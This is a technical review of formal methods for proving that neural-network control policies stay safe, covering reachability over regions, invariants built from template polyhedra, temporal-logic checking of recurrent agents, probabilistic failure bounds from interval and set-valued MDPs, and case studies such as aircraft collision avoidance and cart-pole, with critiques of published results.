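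The cut is essential if the verifier treats the actions and the environment separately. Without it, both actions are possible on [0, 2], and applying right to the whole region gives [0.5, 2.5], which extends outside [0, 2]. Many tools also accept only closed regions, so the first cell must include 0.5. The tie there makes left possible, and applying left to all of [0, 0.5] gives [-0.5, 0], which again extends outside [0, 2]. Adding [-0.5, 0] as a third cell solves this, because the policy always goes right from there and reaches [0, 0.5]. The interval [-0.5, 2] is therefore an invariant.

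A finite-horizon proof only has to show that the regions for the first k steps contain no unsafe state. It doesn't cover step k + 1. In the windy version of the example, a run from 1.5 first becomes unsafe at step six, so a five-step proof for that run would be correct even though the system is unsafe.

On a grid, the verifier can look for an invariant by updating the set of reachable cells until it stops changing. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, the set stopped changing for both systems studied, which are simplified relatives of ACAS X. VerticalCAS, which issues climb and descend advisories, needed 653,600 cells, and its reachable set settled 29 seconds after the aircraft could first be too close horizontally. HorizontalCAS, which issues turn advisories, needed 74.1 million cells and settled 115 seconds after vertical separation could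 first be lost. Neither final set contained a near mid-air collision, so both proofs hold for all time under the assumed aircraft movements. The VerticalCAS proof still held when each assumed acceleration could vary by 5 feet per second squared either way. The original HorizontalCAS proof failed when the turn rates could vary even slightly, but the proof for a retrained version held with variations of 0.2 degrees per second.

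### Why errors grow from step to step

Each step begins with an over-approximation and then over-approximates again, so the errors compound. Suppose runs of the example start in [0.25, 0.75] and the verifier keeps one interval per step. Both actions are possible in this interval, so it grows to [-0.25, 1.25], then [-0.75, 1.75], then [-1.25, 2.25], which includes unsafe states. But no real run from [0.25, 0.75] leaves [0, 1). The error arises even though the action sets are exact at every step, because the verifier applies each action to states where the policy would not take it and then merges the results into one interval.

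The shape of the regions can also cause errors to grow, a problem known as the wrapping effect. For example, if a system rotates every state by 45 degrees around the origin at each step, an upright square centred there returns to its original position after eight steps. But a verifier that encloses each rotated square in a new upright one makes it wider by a factor of √2 every time, so after eight steps its square is 16 times too wide.

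One remedy is to avoid computing a new region at every step. *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops* (2024) distinguishes concrete reachability, which bounds the state one step at a time, from symbolic reachability, which composes several steps into one function and bounds only the final state. Symbolic reachability has no intermediate regions to wrap, but it becomes slow over long horizons. *OVERT* (2021) alternates between the two, for instance computing nine quick one-step regions and then a tight region for step ten.

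Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, also combine them. Their tool, CLIPPER, normally computes a box for each step. If a box fails the safety check, CLIPPER tightens it with linear bounds that run back through all the earlier steps. On 12 standard problems with horizons of 10 to 50 steps, it proved six of the eight claims that hold. None of the six tools they compared could prove the other two, which concern a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft. On a problem with a turning vehicle, where wrapping makes boxes loose, CLIPPER took 79 seconds and CORA took 13, probably because CORA's zonotopes can rotate with the vehicle.

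The mountain car example suggests how conservative over-approximation can make a proof. Julian and Kochenderfer proved that the car always reaches the top if disturbances to its control stay within 0.25. In simulations where the disturbances always opposed the car, it kept reaching the top until they grew to 0.5. Some of that gap may reflect failures that the simulations missed, but smaller cells would probably close part of it.

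### Growing an invariant out of polyhedra

Compounding error is a particular problem for a proof over unlimited time, because the regions must eventually stop spreading. *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) addresses this with template polyhedra, whose faces can point only in directions the user fixes beforehand. The method handles ReLU policies that take the highest-scoring action, and it allows bounded disturbances to both the state and the policy's observations.

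Let X(0) be the set of initial states. At each step the method computes a new set X(t+1), a union of polyhedra that encloses everything reachable from X(t) in one step. It stops with a proof at step k if two conditions hold:

- X(k) lies inside the union of X(0) to X(k-1), so the search has found nothing new.
- None of the sets contains an unsafe state.

If a set touches an unsafe state, the answer is inconclusive. The search may also go on forever.

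To compute a successor, the method takes one polyhedron and one action at a time. For each template direction v, it solves a MILP problem:

- maximise v · s', where s' is the next state
- subject to s lying in the polyhedron
- the network scoring a at least as high as every other action at s, with any allowed error in the observation
- s' = E(s, a) + c, with c an allowed disturbance

The maximum determines how far out the face in direction v has to be. If the environment has several cases, such as a ball in the air and a ball hitting the ground, the method solves a separate problem for each case.

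The constraint on the scores makes this tighter than applying an action to a whole region. In the running example, starting from [1, 2], the first successor is [0.5, 1.5] and the next is [0, 1]. From [0, 1], the solver applies left only to states in [0.5, 1], which gives [0, 0.5], and right only to states in [0, 0.5], which gives [0.5, 1]. Both results lie inside [0, 1], so the search stops with [0, 2] as its invariant. The cut at 0.5 follows from the constraint, so it doesn't have to be found in advance. The constraint allows both actions at a tie, so it is sound under any tie-breaking rule.

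A MILP problem can express linear equations exactly, but not the sines and cosines in the equations for a swinging pole. For these, the method divides the range of the relevant variables into small boxes and uses interval arithmetic to enclose the result over each box. A binary variable for each box indicates whether the state is in it. Smaller boxes give tighter enclosures but require more binary variables. In Bacci's thesis, a user can choose the constant M in the network encoding by experiment, which does not guarantee that M is large enough.

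Bacci and colleagues tested the method on policies for three control problems: hitting a ball downwards to keep it bouncing, speeding up or slowing down a car that is following another (adaptive cruise control), and pushing a cart left or right to keep a pole upright (cart-pole). The policies had two hidden layers of 64 units each, or 32 for the ball, and each proof had a 300-second limit. The averages below cover only successful proofs.

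| Problem | Regions | Proved safe | Average step at which the search closed | Average polyhedra | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | rectangles | 11 of 11 | 237 | 477 | 40 s |
| Bouncing ball | octagons | 11 of 11 | 203 | 411 | 47 s |
| Cruise control, exact sensors | custom template | 20 of 22 | 467 | 610 | 171 s |
| Cruise control, sensor error up to 0.05 | custom template | 5 of 22 | 226 | 337 | 124 s |
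| Cart-pole, steps of 0.001 s | custom template | 4 of 6 | 27 | 18 | 67 s |
| Cart-pole, steps of 0.02 s | custom template | 3 of 6 | 100 | 125 | 174 s |

Rectangles and octagons failed on cruise control for different reasons. In an example that Bacci and colleagues plot, rectangles don't preserve the distance between the cars, so the enclosure soon includes a crash. Octagons preserve the distance, but they also record each car's position along the road. Because both cars keep driving forward, the positions never repeat and the search never finishes. The custom template keeps the distance and the difference in speed but ignores absolute position. In cart-pole, the template also ignores the cart's position. The proof therefore shows that the pole stays up if the cart has unlimited room, which is a weaker claim than success on the usual finite track.

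The cruise control problem, as printed, includes starting states from which a crash is unavoidable. The lead car travels at 28 metres per second and the policy's car starts at 36. The policy can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, so it needs eight seconds to match the lead car's speed, and the gap shrinks by about 32 metres in that time. But some starting gaps are only 30 metres. Either a printed number differs from the one used in the experiments, or the 25 cruise control proofs are wrong. The bouncing ball and cart-pole results do not depend on these numbers.

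Bacci and colleagues also say that only a small fraction of the cruise control policies "remain safe" once the sensors have errors. The experiment shows only that the method could prove safety for 5 of the 22 policies and not for the other 17, some of which may also be safe.

For comparison, they tried computing the range of observations for each action from the network alone, then using those ranges as rules in the environment model. This failed on every policy. The aircraft proofs also analyse the network separately and succeed, but they use hundreds of thousands of cells or more, so the failure is more likely due to coarse ranges than to analysing the network separately. The aircraft proofs had also established safety for all time two years earlier, so the claim by Bacci and colleagues to have the first such method for neural network controllers is too broad. Their advance was to prove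 this without a fixed grid, using regions that can extend without limit in directions that do not matter.

A newer approach guesses the invariant first and then checks it. Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, treat the controller and its environment as one large network that maps a state to the next state. They then use α,β-CROWN to check that this network maps a box into itself. Few systems have a box-shaped invariant, so they train a second, invertible network to change the coordinates until a chosen box works. The box corresponds to a curved region of the original state space. They found invariants for all 45 of their test systems. A baseline they adapted from a method for a related problem found none, though it was not designed for a fixed controller. The proof covers only runs that start inside the invariant, which may not include all the initial states a user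 cares about.

### Temporal logic and policies with memory

Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express claims about a run such as "the pendulum eventually points upwards" or "the agent reaches its target and then stays there", as well as "never enter an unsafe state". In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) verify such claims for one or more agents, including agents whose networks have a memory. Such an agent's next action depends on its memory as well as its observation, so a region has to be a set of state-memory pairs.

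They prove that claims with a fixed horizon are decidable for systems made of linear pieces, and that claims without one are undecidable in general. For a fixed horizon, they first try bound propagation through time, which passes a box of states and memories from step to step. This is fast, but its errors can compound badly. In one of their examples, a small recurrent network always outputs 0, but the upper bound on its output is 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three.

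If the box is too loose, the fallback is recursive MILP, which writes out the constraints for every step up to the horizon and solves them together. This is exact if the system is piecewise linear, but the three control problems below involve trigonometric functions, which are approximated. To reduce the solver's work, adaptive splitting uses the bounds from the first method to find stable ReLUs, for which the solver needs only one case.

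They measured the benefit on Lunar Lander, with a policy that has two recurrent layers of 32 units. These are the times in seconds to check that the lander's tilt is below π/20 after a given number of steps:

| Steps | Earlier tool, RNSVerify | Recursive MILP alone | With bound propagation and adaptive splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.4 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 437.1 | 27.1 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 7,972.0 | 80.4 | 49.6 |
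| 10 | over 10,000 | 2,241.2 | 553.3 |

Hosseini and colleagues describe the gain over recursive MILP as around an order of magnitude at larger horizons, but in their own figures it is a factor of about four at ten steps and less than two at five. The largest gains come in the first few steps, where bound propagation is sometimes enough by itself. In a separate test with two or four agents, running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

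Two further methods are used for claims without a horizon. One of them, lasso search, can disprove an "eventually" claim by finding a run that returns to an earlier state and memory without having reached the goal. The run can then repeat the loop forever. In the running example, the run from 0.5 goes to 0 and back to 0.5, so the claim that x eventually exceeds 1 is false.

The printed algorithm reports a lasso whenever the states possible at one step overlap those possible at an earlier step. This check is too weak, because two different runs can cause such an overlap. A correct check would require a single run to visit the same state twice, which recursive MILP can express. In the running example with initial states [1, 2], the claim is that x eventually falls below 1. After one step, the states that have not yet reached the goal are [1, 1.5]. These overlap the initial states, so the algorithm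 would call the claim false, even though every run reaches the goal within three steps. If the software follows the printed version, its negative answers to "eventually" claims are unreliable.

Lasso search was applied to a pendulum that has to swing upright, looking up to 20 steps ahead. The searches that finished took between about half a minute and 2.4 hours. For the two-layer policy, three of the four searches reached the 10,000-second time limit.

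Proving that a claim always holds requires an invariant, and the algorithm searches for one in two ways. The search for a minimal invariant starts with the initial states and adds successors until nothing new appears, as Bacci and colleagues do. The search for a maximal invariant starts with the whole state space and applies the system to it repeatedly, until every remaining state satisfies the claim. If the state space in the running example is [-2, 4], one step shrinks it to [-1.5, 3.5], and after four steps only [0, 2] remains. Every run is therefore safe from step four onwards, and the verifier only has to check the earlier steps separately.

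This method was tested on cart-pole, using the claim that the cart always stays within 1 unit of the centre and the pole within a given angle. For a policy with 16 recurrent units, it disproved the claim at each of four angles in under 3 seconds. For a policy with two layers of 16, it reported proofs at all four angles in 5 to 12 seconds.

Some of these results are doubtful. For a policy with 32 units, the algorithm found an invariant for the strictest angle, π/40, in 41 seconds, but none for the three looser angles, even though a pole that stays within π/40 also stays within the others. Three of the four proofs for the two-layer policy use a maximal invariant found at a search depth of 1. For these proofs to hold, the cart would have to get within 1 unit of the centre in at most one step from anywhere in its state space. But its position ranges from -4.8 to 4.8, and a stationary cart at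 4.8 can't travel the required 3.8 units in one step. Those three proofs cannot be right unless the search began from a smaller set than the paper describes.

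## What changes when the policy or the world acts at random?

The running example is unsafe if the policy samples its action, because from any state above 1.5 it moves right with probability 0.378 and lands above 2. A reachability analysis would report only that runs can reach the unsafe set, even if the probability were one in a billion. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, raise this objection to earlier safety proofs for aircraft collision avoidance. Those proofs hold only while each aircraft's acceleration stays within assumed limits. If the limits are wide enough, some sequence of accelerations will probably lead to a collision, and the analysis classifies the system as unsafe however unlikely that sequence is.

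The claim to prove is therefore an upper bound on the probability of failure. Let F(k, s) be the probability that a run from state s reaches an unsafe state within k steps. It follows a simple recursion:

- F(k, s) = 1 if s is unsafe
- F(0, s) = 0 if s is safe
- otherwise, F(k, s) = sum over possible next states s' of P(s') F(k - 1, s')

A computer can evaluate this exactly for a single starting state with finitely many possible outcomes per step. But the bound has to hold for every starting state, not just on average, so the verifier again has to work with regions of states.

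The horizon k matters more than it did for deterministic systems. The sampling policy moves right with probability 0.62 when x is negative, so a run cannot drift left forever. Each time the run comes back towards 0.5, there is a fixed chance that the next few moves all go right and take it past 2. Over unlimited time, the run fails with probability 1, but a bound on the probability of failure within k steps can still be informative.

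"Probabilistic verification" also has another meaning. Marzari and colleagues use the term mainly for methods that relax the guarantee to save computation, for instance by giving an answer that is correct only with high confidence. A bound on F(k, s) concerns a probability, but its proof can be as certain as any in the previous section.

### Actions that can fail

Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, consider a policy that always takes the highest-scoring action but controls unreliable hardware. Their method, MOSAIC, uses a fault model that lists, for each action the policy might choose, the sequences of actions that may actually happen and the probability of each. If the hardware sometimes ignores a command, one of that command's sequences is empty. If an action is "sticky", one of its sequences contains the action twice.

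MOSAIC turns the system into a Markov decision process (MDP) whose states are regions. An MDP offers one or more choices in each state, and each choice has fixed probabilities for the next state. Here the choices represent where in a region the real state might lie, whereas in reinforcement learning the agent makes them to maximize reward. MOSAIC divides each region into parts on which the policy takes a single action and creates one choice for each part. A solver then takes the worst choice at every step.

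Suppose a faulty motor in the running example reverses each command with probability 0.1. The highest-score policy switches from right to left at 0.5, so the region [0, 1] has two choices:

- From [0, 0.5), the state moves to [0.5, 1) with probability 0.9 and to [-0.5, 0) with probability 0.1.
- From [0.5, 1], the state moves to [0, 0.5] with probability 0.9 and to [1, 1.5] with probability 0.1.

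A run that starts below 0.5 cannot pass 2 in three steps. A run that starts between 0.5 and 1 can do so only if the motor reverses three commands in a row, which has probability 0.001. The solver therefore returns 0.001 as the three-step bound for all of [0, 1]. This bound is exact for states above 0.5 and too high for the rest.

The probabilities are single numbers because the fault model depends only on the chosen action, and the action is the same throughout each part. This condition is hard to meet when the regions are boxes, because no finite set of boxes can exactly follow a slanted boundary between two actions. The MDP is sound only if it includes a choice for every possible action in each box where the action remains undecided, but the published pseudocode creates choices only for boxes where it has determined the action.

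Solving the MDP gives an upper bound on the probability of failure from a given set of starting states. It also identifies the starting regions whose bound is below an acceptable threshold. If a region's bound is too high, MOSAIC splits that region, rebuilds the part of the MDP that follows from it and solves the MDP again.

Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on a pendulum and on cart-pole, with policies of three 64-unit layers and a 0.2 probability that each action happens twice. They could build and solve the MDP for up to seven steps. The pendulum's MDP reached about 225,000 states after 50 rounds of refinement. The cart-pole's had about 75,000 states and took half an hour. The bound was 0 for part of the pendulum's starting region, and refinement enlarged that part. Large parts of the cart-pole's starting region had bounds close to 0.

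These horizons are short. A step in the standard cart-pole environment lasts 0.02 seconds, so seven steps cover about a seventh of a second. The results also lack a comparison with simulated failure rates, so where the bound is high, readers can't tell whether the policy is dangerous or the regions are too coarse.

### Random outcomes and aircraft collisions

Katz and colleagues also start with a policy that takes the highest-scoring action, but in their work the environment is random. An action has finitely many outcomes with known probabilities. They divide the state space into cells and use a network verifier to find A(c), the set of actions the policy may take somewhere in cell c. They then compute a failure bound for every cell:

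bound(c) = highest value, over actions a in A(c), of: sum over outcomes i of p(i) × (highest bound among the cells that outcome i can reach)

Cells that overlap the unsafe set have a bound of 1. The formula pessimistically assumes that the policy takes the worst action in A(c) at every state in c, and that each outcome leads to the worst cell it could reach. For example, if an outcome with probability 0.1 can lead to either of two cells, with bounds of 0.02 and 0.3, it adds 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 to the sum, even if nearly all the states in c lead to the safer cell.

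To limit the first source of error, the method starts with one cell that covers everything and splits any cell in which more than one action is possible, down to a minimum size, so the smallest cells end up along the boundaries between actions. Before calling the verifier on a cell, the method runs the network at the cell's corners. If two corners give different actions, it splits the cell without calling the verifier. The corner results also help it choose which dimensions to split. On the full aircraft problem, this took 656 seconds, compared with an estimated 16,000 seconds for a uniform grid of the smallest cells.

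The verified policy comes from VerticalCAS, the climb-and-descend system from the previous section. It has one network for each previous advisory. Each network has five layers of 25 units and scores nine possible advisories. The inputs are the vertical distance between the aircraft, their two vertical speeds and the time until they are within 500 feet horizontally. That time starts at up to 40 seconds and falls by one second every step, so the horizon is effectively 40 steps. Failure means the aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically when the time runs out.

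In this model, the pilot of the system's own aircraft responds to the previous advisory rather than the current one, which amounts to a short delay. When an advisory is active, the pilot accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time. The intruder accelerates up, down or not at all with equal probability.

Katz and colleagues first tried a reduced version in which the intruder always descends at 90 feet per second. They compared the worst failure bound 40 seconds ahead with and without extra splitting of cells. One rule splits a cell if a single outcome can lead to cells whose bounds differ by more than a threshold. Another splits a cell if the bounds for different possible actions differ too much.

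| Extra splitting | Cells | Time | Bound on collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
| By outcome, threshold 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 s | 1.0 |
| By outcome, threshold 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| By outcome, threshold 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| By outcome and action, threshold 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

An accurate description of the policy alone gave a bound of 1, which is uninformative because it is true of any system. Nearly all the improvement came from reducing the error in where each outcome leads. Splitting by action as well took about four times as long and lowered the bound by only 12%, possibly because the earlier splitting had already dealt with most of the policy's boundaries. Even the final division used about 5% as many cells as a uniform grid of the smallest cells would.

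The bound for the full problem is 0.0605, which took about ten days to compute on nine processor cores. The highest value came from a cell in which both aircraft are descending fast, with the intruder about 660 feet below. If both aircraft start in level flight, the bound is 0.0473.

The six percent chance of collision is an upper bound for the worst encounter in the model, where pilots often do the opposite of what the system tells them. It is not a rate per flight. Katz and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations from each of various starting points. The failure rates were close to the bounds but lower, and the dangerous states were in the same places. This suggests that most of the six percent comes from the pessimistic assumptions about pilots rather than from the over-approximation. The model may also understate the risk in one way, because it draws a new acceleration every second, whereas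 a confused pilot might keep making the same mistake for several seconds.

Early in the work, the calculation also exposed an error in the bounds used to generate the policy, which might otherwise have been easy to miss.

### Why a sampling policy needs intervals

A softmax policy can take any action in any state, so the method for aircraft would treat the policy as always taking the worst one. In the running example, the method would bound the failure probability from [1.5, 2] by 1 because the policy can move right, even though it does so with a probability of only 0.378 there.

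In their 2022 paper, Bacci and Parker keep the probabilities but allow for the fact that they vary within a region. Their abstraction is an interval MDP, which consists of:

- a finite set of regions, some of them initial
- one or more numbered choices in each region
- for each region, choice and possible successor, either a probability of exactly 0 or an interval [low, high] with low above 0
- a "fail" label on every region that contains at least one unsafe state

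The choices play the same role as in MOSAIC. Each region R is divided into parts R1, R2, ..., and choice j describes what happens if the real state is in Rj. The verifier uses the score ranges and the softmax rule to bound the probability of each action over Rj, and computes the region that the action leads to. If several actions lead from Rj to the same successor, the verifier adds their lower bounds to get the low end of the probability interval and their upper bounds to get the high end, which can be capped at 1.

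Dividing a region narrows the probability intervals, because the policy behaves more uniformly on a smaller part. It also makes the successors smaller, so fewer of them touch the unsafe set.

Both effects appear in the running example. On [1, 2], the interval bounds calculated earlier give a probability of at most 0.622 for moving right. Moving right leads to [1.5, 2.5], which is labeled fail. The one-step bound on the probability of failure is therefore 0.622 for the whole region, although the true probability is 0.378 for states above 1.5 and 0 for the others.

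We now divide the region at 1.5. On each half, the left score lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so the probability of moving right lies between 0.269 and 0.5. Moving right from [1, 1.5] leads to [1.5, 2], which is safe, so the one-step bound is 0. Moving right from [1.5, 2] leads to [2, 2.5], which is not safe, so the bound is 0.5. If we treat the halves as two choices within one region, they share a single bound of 0.5, but if we treat them as separate regions, each keeps its own bound. Linear bounds on the scores would do better than either approach, giving 0.378 immediately.

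### Robust value iteration

To solve an interval MDP over k steps, Bacci and Parker use robust value iteration, which works backwards from the end of the horizon. Let V(k, R) be the failure bound for region R with k steps left:

- V(k, R) = 1 if R has the fail label
- V(0, R) = 0 if it does not
- otherwise, V(k, R) = highest value, over choices j and over probabilities p inside the intervals for j, of: sum over successors R' of p(R') V(k - 1, R')

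The probabilities p must add up to 1. To find the worst ones, we can first give every successor its lowest allowed probability, then assign the remaining probability in order from the highest V to the lowest, moving to the next successor when the current one reaches its upper limit.

These are the results for the running example when the two halves are separate regions and the scores come from interval propagation. The true values are for the worst state in each region.

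| Steps | [1, 1.5], true | [1, 1.5], bound | [1.5, 2], true | [1.5, 2], bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.378 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.143 | 0.25 | 0.378 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.143 | 0.25 | 0.466 | 0.625 |

For example, in the worst case over three steps from [1.5, 2], the agent moves right with probability 0.5 and fails at once, or moves left with probability 0.5 and then has a 0.25 probability of failing from [1, 1.5] within two steps. The total probability of failure is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625.

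The errors multiply along a run. The bound on a single move right is too high by a factor of 1.32, and the bound on two moves right in a row is too high by the square of that, or 1.75. If a failure takes ten unlikely moves in a row, the same error in each would make the bound too high by a factor of about 17.

### Why the result is an upper bound

Bacci and Parker prove by induction on the number of steps that if s lies in R, then F(k, s) is at most V(k, R).

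With no steps left, F(0, s) is 1 only if s is unsafe. In that case, any region R that contains s has the fail label, so V(0, R) is also 1.

Now suppose the theorem holds for k - 1 steps. If R has the fail label, V(k, R) is 1 and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, s is safe and lies in some part Rj, and the argument has three steps:

- F(k, s) is the sum over actions a of P(a) F(k - 1, s'), where P(a) is the true probability of a at s and s' is the state that a leads to.
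- Each s' lies in the successor region for a, so by assumption F(k - 1, s') is at most V(k - 1, R') for that region. Replacing one with the other can only increase the sum.
- The true probabilities at s lie inside the intervals for choice j and add up to 1. They are therefore among the options that V(k, R) maximises over, so the increased sum is at most V(k, R).

The proof in the appendix of the paper's preprint has a gap at the last step. It uses the upper end of every interval instead of the true probabilities, and these upper ends don't usually add up to 1. On [1.5, 2], for example, they are 0.5 for right and 0.731 for left, a total of 1.231, so no interval MDP would allow them. Using the true probabilities closes the gap, and the theorem is correct.

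V takes the maximum over both the choices and the probabilities, and Bacci and Parker call it the max-max value. They also define a max-min value, which takes the worst choice but the most favourable probabilities. They warn that the max-min value isn't necessarily a lower bound on the probability of failure.

In the running example, suppose [1, 2] is one region and its two halves are the choices. The maximum over choices selects [1.5, 2], where the most favourable probability of moving right is 0.269, so the one-step max-min value is 0.269. But a run from 1.2 cannot fail in one step. The max-min value is computed for the most dangerous part of the region, and the real state may be somewhere else.

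A valid lower bound needs the minimum over both choices and probabilities, and a fail label only on regions that are entirely unsafe. Without that labelling rule, the minimum can be too high. If [1.5, 2] is a region by itself with only one choice, the minimum is still 0.269, because the successor [2, 2.5] is labelled fail even though the state 2 is safe. A run from exactly 1.5 can only get as far as 2, so its true probability of failing is 0. Bacci and Parker suggest that the max-min value could still help to decide where to refine.

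In tests on three control problems over horizons of 6 to 20 steps, the method's bounds varied widely with the shape and size of the regions.

### Tighter models than interval MDPs

An interval MDP bounds the probability of each successor separately, which discards information about how the probabilities are related. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) gives an example that divides a random disturbance into five equally likely pieces. From a given region, the first piece leads to cell 1 or 2, the second to cell 2 or 3, and so on up to the fifth, which leads to cell 5 or 6. No cell is certain to receive any probability, so every lower bound is 0. The upper bound is 1/5 for the two end cells and 2/5 for the rest.

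These intervals allow a distribution that puts 1/5 on cell 1, 2/5 on cell 2 and 2/5 on cell 3. The real system can't produce this distribution, because the fifth piece of the disturbance always leads to cell 5 or 6, so those two cells together must receive at least 1/5. If cells 1 to 3 are the dangerous ones, the interval MDP will exaggerate the risk, giving a worst-case probability of 1 of entering them in one step when the real probability is at most 4/5.

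Smaller cells don't solve the problem. With 1,000 cells arranged in the same way, most have an upper bound of 2/1,000, so the solver can always put all the probability on roughly the worse half.

Gracia and Lahijanian propose two alternatives. A multi-interval MDP adds bounds on the total probability of groups of cells, such as "cells 5 and 6 together receive at least 1/5". This requires a linear program for each region and action at every iteration. A set-valued MDP instead assigns each piece of the disturbance its exact probability and lets the solver choose the worst cell that the piece can reach. The value of an action is then easy to compute:

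sum over pieces c of P(c) × (worst value among the cells that c can reach)

They prove that a set-valued MDP is always at least as tight as a multi-interval MDP with the same cells and the same pieces of the disturbance, whichever groups the multi-interval MDP uses. The result also covers interval MDPs, which are a special case of multi-interval MDPs.

They compared the models on two versions of a unicycle steering towards a goal and on the heating of several rooms. These are some of the largest cases, with the average gap between the upper and lower bounds on the probability of success:

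| System | Cells | Gap, interval | Gap, set-valued | Solving time, interval | Solving time, set-valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, 2 dimensions | 5,626 | 0.048 | 0.020 | 16.9 min | 4.5 min |
| Unicycle, 3 dimensions | 27,001 | 0.497 | 0.260 | 6.8 min | 24.4 min |
| Four rooms | 20,737 | 0.150 | 0.021 | 1.1 min | 6.8 min |

The set-valued model was much tighter in every case. Gracia and Lahijanian conclude that it offers the best trade-off overall, but it was faster only on the two-dimensional system and took several times as long on the other two. The multi-interval model was slower still and reached the six-hour time limit on the two finest versions of the three-dimensional unicycle.

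None of these systems has a neural network policy, and no published work seems to apply either model to one by name. But the formula that Katz and colleagues used for aircraft in 2021 has the same form as the one for set-valued MDPs, with outcomes in place of the pieces of the disturbance. So they had in effect already applied a set-valued model to a neural network policy.

The benefit is less clear when the policy itself is random. One way to sample an action is to draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and go right if u is below the probability of going right. On [1.5, 2], interval propagation puts that probability between 0.269 and 0.5. The policy therefore always goes right if u is below 0.269 and always goes left if u is above 0.5. For values in between, the solver can choose either action. With two actions, this set-valued model allows exactly the same distributions as the interval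 MDP, so it has no advantage. The models can differ when there are more actions, but for neural network policies the set-valued model probably helps mainly in random environments.

*On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, examines whether the bounds converge to the true probability as the cells shrink. It points out that finer cells can make an abstraction's bounds worse, but proves that the bounds from set-valued MDPs do converge, for any finite horizon and for a broad class of temporal logic claims. Interval MDPs built in the usual way, from the sets of states reachable in one step, have no such guarantee, though other ways of building them might do better.

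The convergence theorem assumes that the next state has a bounded probability density, so that the randomness is spread smoothly over a range of states. Many models of neural network policies do not meet this condition. In the models of Bacci and Parker and of Katz and colleagues, for example, each state has only finitely many possible successors. The same is true of the running example, and its bounds do not converge everywhere. Any cell around 1.5, however small, contains states just above 1.5, where the one-step failure probability is 0.378, and states just below, where it is 0. The bound for the cell therefore cannot fall below 0.378.

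Interval MDPs are still used, particularly where the probabilities themselves are uncertain. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) builds them from sampled runs of a system whose disturbances have an unknown distribution. A set-valued MDP requires the exact probability of each piece of the disturbance, which samples can only estimate. The intervals can account for the estimation error, but the resulting guarantee holds only with a stated level of confidence.

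## Which region shapes and splitting rules work best?

Neither the induction for deterministic policies nor the interval MDP theorem depends on the shape of the regions, so a verifier can use boxes, octagons or any other shapes that cover the states and still get a sound result. The shape affects only how tight the bounds are and how long they take to compute.

### What each shape can express

A template is a list of directions. To enclose a set of states, the verifier finds how far the set extends in each direction and places a face of the enclosing shape there. A box uses the axes as its directions, so each face limits one variable. An octagon also limits the sum and difference of every pair of variables. A general template can contain any direction, such as x - 2y.

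With one state variable, all of these shapes are intervals. To see how they differ, suppose the input x of the running example is p - q, where p is the agent's position and q is a target's position, and states with p - q above 2 are unsafe. Suppose also that the reachable states are those with q between 0 and 3 and p - q between 0 and 1, so all of them are safe. The smallest box around them has p from 0 to 4 and q from 0 to 3. It includes the state p = 4, q = 0, where p - q is 4, so the verifier raises a false alarm. An octagon can also bound p - q, so it encloses the set exactly.

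The shape also determines how well regions can follow the boundary between two actions. The policy goes left when p - q is at least 0.5. In the square with p from 1 to 2 and q from 0.5 to 1.5, that boundary is the diagonal. One cut along it gives two regions with a single action each, apart from the tie on the line. A verifier limited to boxes has to keep quartering every box that the diagonal crosses. After five rounds it has 94 boxes, and the diagonal still crosses 32 of them.

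If the network's input were p - 2q, octagons would have the same problem, and the user would have to add that direction to the template. Such slopes are common in control. For instance, whether a car should brake depends on a combination of gap and speed, and the right slope is rarely exactly 1.

Zheng and Yao (2026), in *Analyzing the Analyzers*, measure the precision of such shapes by counting false members. One of their examples is the set of positive whole numbers x and y with xy ≤ 6, which has 14 members. The smallest box around it contains 36 pairs, so 22 are false. An octagon adds the limit x + y ≤ 7, which leaves 7 false pairs in ordinary arithmetic. (Zheng and Yao count 13, because they use 3-bit numbers and large sums wrap around to small ones.)

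On 2,006 formulas from the analysis of C programs, boxes had an average precision of 76.1% and octagons 77.2%. The median analysis took 0.48 seconds with boxes and 4.65 seconds with octagons, about ten times as long for one extra percentage point of precision. This comparison may not carry over to policies, because the laws of motion tie position and speed together more closely than most variables in a program are tied to each other.

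### What each shape costs

With n state variables, a box has 2n faces and an octagon has up to 2n². For four variables, a box has 8 faces and an octagon up to 32. For six, a box has 12 and an octagon up to 72. The method of Bacci and colleagues solves one MILP problem per action for each face of a successor region, so an octagon can require several times as many MILP problems as a box.

A general template can take less computation than an octagon if the user knows which directions matter. The custom template for cruise control had only eight faces for six variables. These faces bounded the gap, the difference in speed, the lead car's speed and the other car's acceleration, each from above and below. The cart-pole template also had eight faces, forming an octagon over the pole's angle and angular velocity. Ordinary boxes and octagons failed on both problems.

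Fixed directions also make regions easy to store and compare. A region is a list of numbers, one per direction, and it lies inside another region if none of its numbers is larger than the other's number for the same direction. According to *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, the computation needed for octagon operations grows cubically with the number of variables, while for general polyhedra, whose directions are unrestricted, it grows exponentially. *The Octagon Abstract Domain* explains that most of the computation for octagons goes into deriving implied limits, such as x ≤ 3 from x - y ≤ 1 and y ≤ 2.

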